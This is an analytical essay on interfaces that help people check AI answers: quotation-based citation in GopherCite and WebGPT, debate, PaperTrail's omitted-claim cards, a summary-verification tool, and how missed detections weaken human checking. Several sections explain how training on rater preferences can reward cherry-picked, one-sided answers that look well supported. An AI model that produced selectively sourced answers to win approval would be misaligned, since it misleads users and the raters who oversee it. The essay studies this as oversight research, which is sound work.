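GopherCite could give only one quotation, so it could not support many answers that need two. The question about the poem "9-3" is an example, because the poem doesn't date the match and a match report might not mention the poem. To accept the answer, a rater would need both passages and an argument that they concern the same match. Menick and colleagues leave such reasoning to later work.

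Some claims are hard to support with a quotation. "No US President was ever an AI researcher" is plainly true, but unless somebody has written that sentence down, the obvious way to support it is to list every president's occupations. A rater would have to read dozens of short biographies to confirm something they already believed.

A claim that no president has done AI research is much easier to check if an opposing model searches for a counterexample. If the model names a president, the rater has only one biography to check. If it finds none, the rater can accept the claim, though a failed search is poor evidence if the model is weak or did not search thoroughly.

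Statistical claims are even harder to support with a highlighted passage. Menick and colleagues give the example "less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word 'foam'". A single article can't establish this, whether or not it contains the word. The evidence is a count, so an interface would have to show how the system chose and counted the articles, and let the rater repeat part of the work.

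### Why training rewards convincing references

Training could reward cherry-picking, as Nakano and colleagues warned. In an invented example, ten studies have tested a food supplement and three of them found a benefit. Answer A states that the supplement works and quotes one of the three. Answer B states that the evidence is mixed and quotes a study from each side. A rater who follows WebGPT's instructions first looks for unsupported claims and finds none in either answer. The rater next considers whether each answer addresses the core question, and A does so more plainly. If enough raters choose A, the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers like it.

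Selection then magnifies the effect. If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a one-sided answer as persuasive as A, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts does so is:

1 − 0.95^64 ≈ 96%

A reward model that prefers such answers will nearly always have one to pick.

Some raters would prefer answer B for its balance. Nakano and colleagues didn't measure how often WebGPT cherry-picked, but they saw early signs of it in the way WebGPT accepted the assumptions in questions. They expected cherry-picking to become a bigger problem with more capable models and more subjective questions.

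Both teams propose debate, a method that Irving and two colleagues described in 2018. Models search for evidence on opposite sides, and a person judges between them. In the supplement example, the opponent would quote one of the seven studies that found no benefit, and the rater would learn what answer A had left out. Training would then favour answers that still convince the rater after the opponent replies, which would discourage models from leaving out the other studies.

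Debate gives the rater more to read. An opponent can also cherry-pick, and could make a settled question look open by quoting the one dissenting paper. The rater would then need to know how many studies support each side, which a pair of quotations does not show. Neither WebGPT nor GopherCite included an opponent, so their results can't settle whether debate works as a remedy.

### PaperTrail's list of omitted claims

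An interface can also show what an answer left out without arguing against it. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, describe a tool that does this for researchers who question a chatbot about scientific papers. It breaks both the papers and the answer into claims and compares the two lists:

1. Before anyone asks a question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reads each paper a paragraph at a time and lists its claims. A program stores the sentences closest in meaning to each claim as evidence, along with the sentences before and after them.
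2. When the user asks a question, a model writes an ordinary answer. Gemini then splits the answer into claims and the evidence given for them, and software marks these in the text.
3. A program finds the paper claims closest in meaning to the question, and Gemini selects the most relevant.
4. Gemini pairs each claim in the answer with a paper claim that means the same, if there is one.

The results appear in a panel on the right. Paper claims that match the answer are on teal cards under "Claims included in answer", and relevant paper claims with no match are on red cards under "Claims omitted from answer". A bar above them shows how much of the relevant material the answer covered. Clicking a claim in the answer greys out the text around it and marks the matching card.

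PaperTrail also flags evidence in the answer that seems too different in meaning from the papers. It scores similarity, with 1 as the closest match, and flags anything below 0.55. The researchers set this threshold low, after trying it on five examples, to spare users constant warnings. This kind of test is poor at catching small errors. For example, it would probably treat "the base lowers the cost" and "the base raises the cost" as a close match.

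The red cards can show an omitted claim only if the software extracted that claim from the paper. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested the extraction on 50 biomedical abstracts in which people had marked the claims, and it recovered 88% of them. On 50 passages whose reference claims came from an older language model, it recovered 62%, though some of those reference claims may have been poor.

The comparison was also slow, taking about 90 seconds on average for a new question, because several of the model's steps could not start until earlier ones finished. The researchers prepared answers to a bank of suggested questions in advance, so those answers appeared without delay.

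### Lower trust, the same amount of editing

Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA tried PaperTrail and a simpler interface that showed the exact source text when they clicked a highlighted sentence in the answer. Each participant edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one with each interface. The first draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the second defended one of those papers against imagined reviewers. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task.

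They measured reliance by how little of the draft people changed:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (words in the longer version)

The count ignores common words such as "the" and treats different forms of a word as the same. A score of 1 means the participant made no counted edits.

| Average | Source highlights | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, out of 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
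| Reliance, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their own work, out of 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Clicks | 8.26 | 12.47 |

People trusted the model significantly less when PaperTrail showed them its omissions and unsupported claims, but they didn't edit its draft significantly more. Usability was also significantly lower with PaperTrail. No other differences were significant.

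Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this largely to time, effort and a crowded screen. One participant called the tool "excruciatingly slow", and another could read only a line or two at a time on a small laptop. A third relied on the AI more because time was short. The researchers also suggest that people may have left the draft alone because they expected PaperTrail to warn them of serious problems.

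Another explanation is that PaperTrail analysed the chatbot's answers, while participants edited a separate draft that it hadn't analysed. Participants who saw a red card had to work out whether the draft left out the same point, then find a place to add it. A tool that marked omissions in the draft itself might have changed their behaviour more.

Reliance is also a crude measure of good checking. The score barely changes when someone deletes one false sentence, but it drops a lot when someone rewrites every sentence for style. The researchers did not assess the quality of the edited texts, so we can't tell whether participants removed unsupported claims or added missing ones. We also can't tell whether the lower trust was deserved. The sample was small and scores varied widely, so the researchers could have missed a moderate change in editing. They also excluded 12 other people who finished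 the study, some because the system's delays had kept them from using it properly.

A source highlight can show only what the answer included. The red cards addressed that gap, but only for the four papers in the collection. If the user has chosen papers from one side of a dispute, a tool like this will report full coverage even though the other side is missing.

### A map of doubtful sentences

Other tools try to direct people to the parts of a text most likely to be wrong. In July 2026, Xu and colleagues published Summary Verification Space, a tool for checking summaries of many documents. They argue that an ordinary citation link gives readers access to a source but doesn't show which sentences need checking.

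The tool splits each sentence of a summary into separate claims and searches every source document for evidence. It keeps a source sentence if the meaning is close enough to the claim or if the two share enough words, measured as:

overlap = words shared by the claim and the source sentence / words in the claim

A language model, GPT-5.1 by default, then reads the collected sentences, labels each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient evidence, and explains the label. The colour of a summary sentence reflects the mix of labels on its claims, so a reader can quickly see which sentences have problems. Selecting a claim opens the model's explanation and highlights the evidence in the documents.

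In one example, a summary sentence said that Hurricane Harvey gained strength over warm water and reached Texas as a Category 5 storm with winds of 130 mph. The tool marked the first claim as supported and the second as contradicted, and highlighted two source sentences that put the storm in Category 4. A reader might miss such a small error. However, the label covered the whole second claim, including the wind speed, and 130 mph does belong in Category 4. A reader who rejected the whole claim would discard a correct figure.

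The tool can also show that a summary omits a whole subject. One of its layouts places similar documents near each other and puts a marker for each summary sentence close to the documents that match it. In a collection of 30 business articles and 30 science articles, the markers clustered around the business articles. A group of 26 documents about dark matter and experimental aircraft engines had no markers nearby. Highlights inside the summary could not have shown this omission, because the summary had no text about those documents to highlight.

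### How well the summary tool worked

Eighteen people each answered ten questions with each of three arrangements of the source documents. One was an ordinary list, and another was the layout that groups similar documents. The third placed the most relevant documents nearest the summary and ordered them from top to bottom to follow the summary's sentences.

| Average | List | Grouped by similarity | Ordered to follow the summary |
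|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 10 | 6.33 | 8.61 | 8.61 |
| Time in minutes | 12.25 | 10.68 | 8.24 |
| Confidence out of 7 | 5.64 | 6.24 | 6.31 |
| Mental demand rating | 4.11 | 2.83 | 2.17 |

Both canvases clearly beat the list, but by a simple calculation from the reported gains, more than half of the improvement in accuracy with either canvas came from two of the ten questions. Those two were about coverage, asking which topics the sources discussed and how many documents dealt with a given topic.

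The results were much weaker for finding errors. On the question asking for a contradicted claim, the layout grouped by similarity had a 17-point advantage over the list, but the three layouts did not differ significantly overall. On the question asking for an unsupported claim, the layouts did not differ significantly in accuracy, time or confidence.

This is unsurprising, because everyone saw the same labels and the same highlighted evidence. Participants could find a contradicted claim by looking for its label, wherever the documents were. The study therefore tested the arrangement of the sources, not the labels. It had no group without labels, so it can't show whether labels help people find errors, and it didn't test what people do when a label is wrong.

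### What happens when the detector misses an error

A warning saves time because the reader can spend less effort on everything without one. The same saving becomes a weakness when the detector overlooks an error. Let d be the share of errors that the detector flags, f the share of flagged errors that the rater then catches, and u the share of unflagged errors that the rater catches anyway. Then:

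share of errors caught = d × f + (1 − d) × u

Suppose a rater working alone catches 70% of errors. With the detector, the same rater catches 95% of flagged errors but only 20% of the others, having grown used to skipping whatever isn't flagged. The rater's total rises to 80% if the detector flags 80% of errors, but falls to 65% if it flags only 60%. With these invented figures, the detector has to find about two-thirds of the errors before it helps.

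Neither study measured d or u. But people may well neglect unflagged text, since the creative professionals who saw coloured quotations paid much less attention to the green ones.

Xu and colleagues designed their tool so that users can check the model's work. It keeps the original sentence beside the claims that the model extracted from it and gives reasons and evidence for each label, so a reader can notice a distorted claim or a bad argument. But readers have to open the claim to see these, and they have little reason to do so when the sentence is coloured as fully supported.

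An error in the search is even harder to catch. If the evidence filter misses a contradicting sentence, the judging model never receives it, and the interface collapses it into a small placeholder with the rest of the surrounding text. The reader then sees a claim marked as supported beside evidence that does support it. PaperTrail has a similar weakness, since a relevant claim that the filter discards does not appear in the list of omissions.

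Search failures can also raise false alarms. Martin-Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that users can't easily tell whether PaperTrail flagged a claim because the model made a mistake or because the papers didn't cover the point. A rater who investigates several flags and finds no mistakes may start to ignore them.

The model that writes an answer and the model that checks it may also make the same mistakes. PaperTrail's study used Gemini to answer questions and to match the claims, and the summary tool uses GPT-5.1 by default to write summaries and to judge them. A different judge model would reduce this risk, but models trained on similar text may still share some errors.

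A developer can estimate what the detector misses by having raters check a random sample of unflagged claims, without telling the raters that the detector had passed them. If the raters find no errors in n claims, the developer can be about 95% confident that the error rate among unflagged claims is below 3/n. With a sample of 100, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%. The raters need the full sources and time to search them, because a check that relied on the same highlighted passages would miss the same errors.
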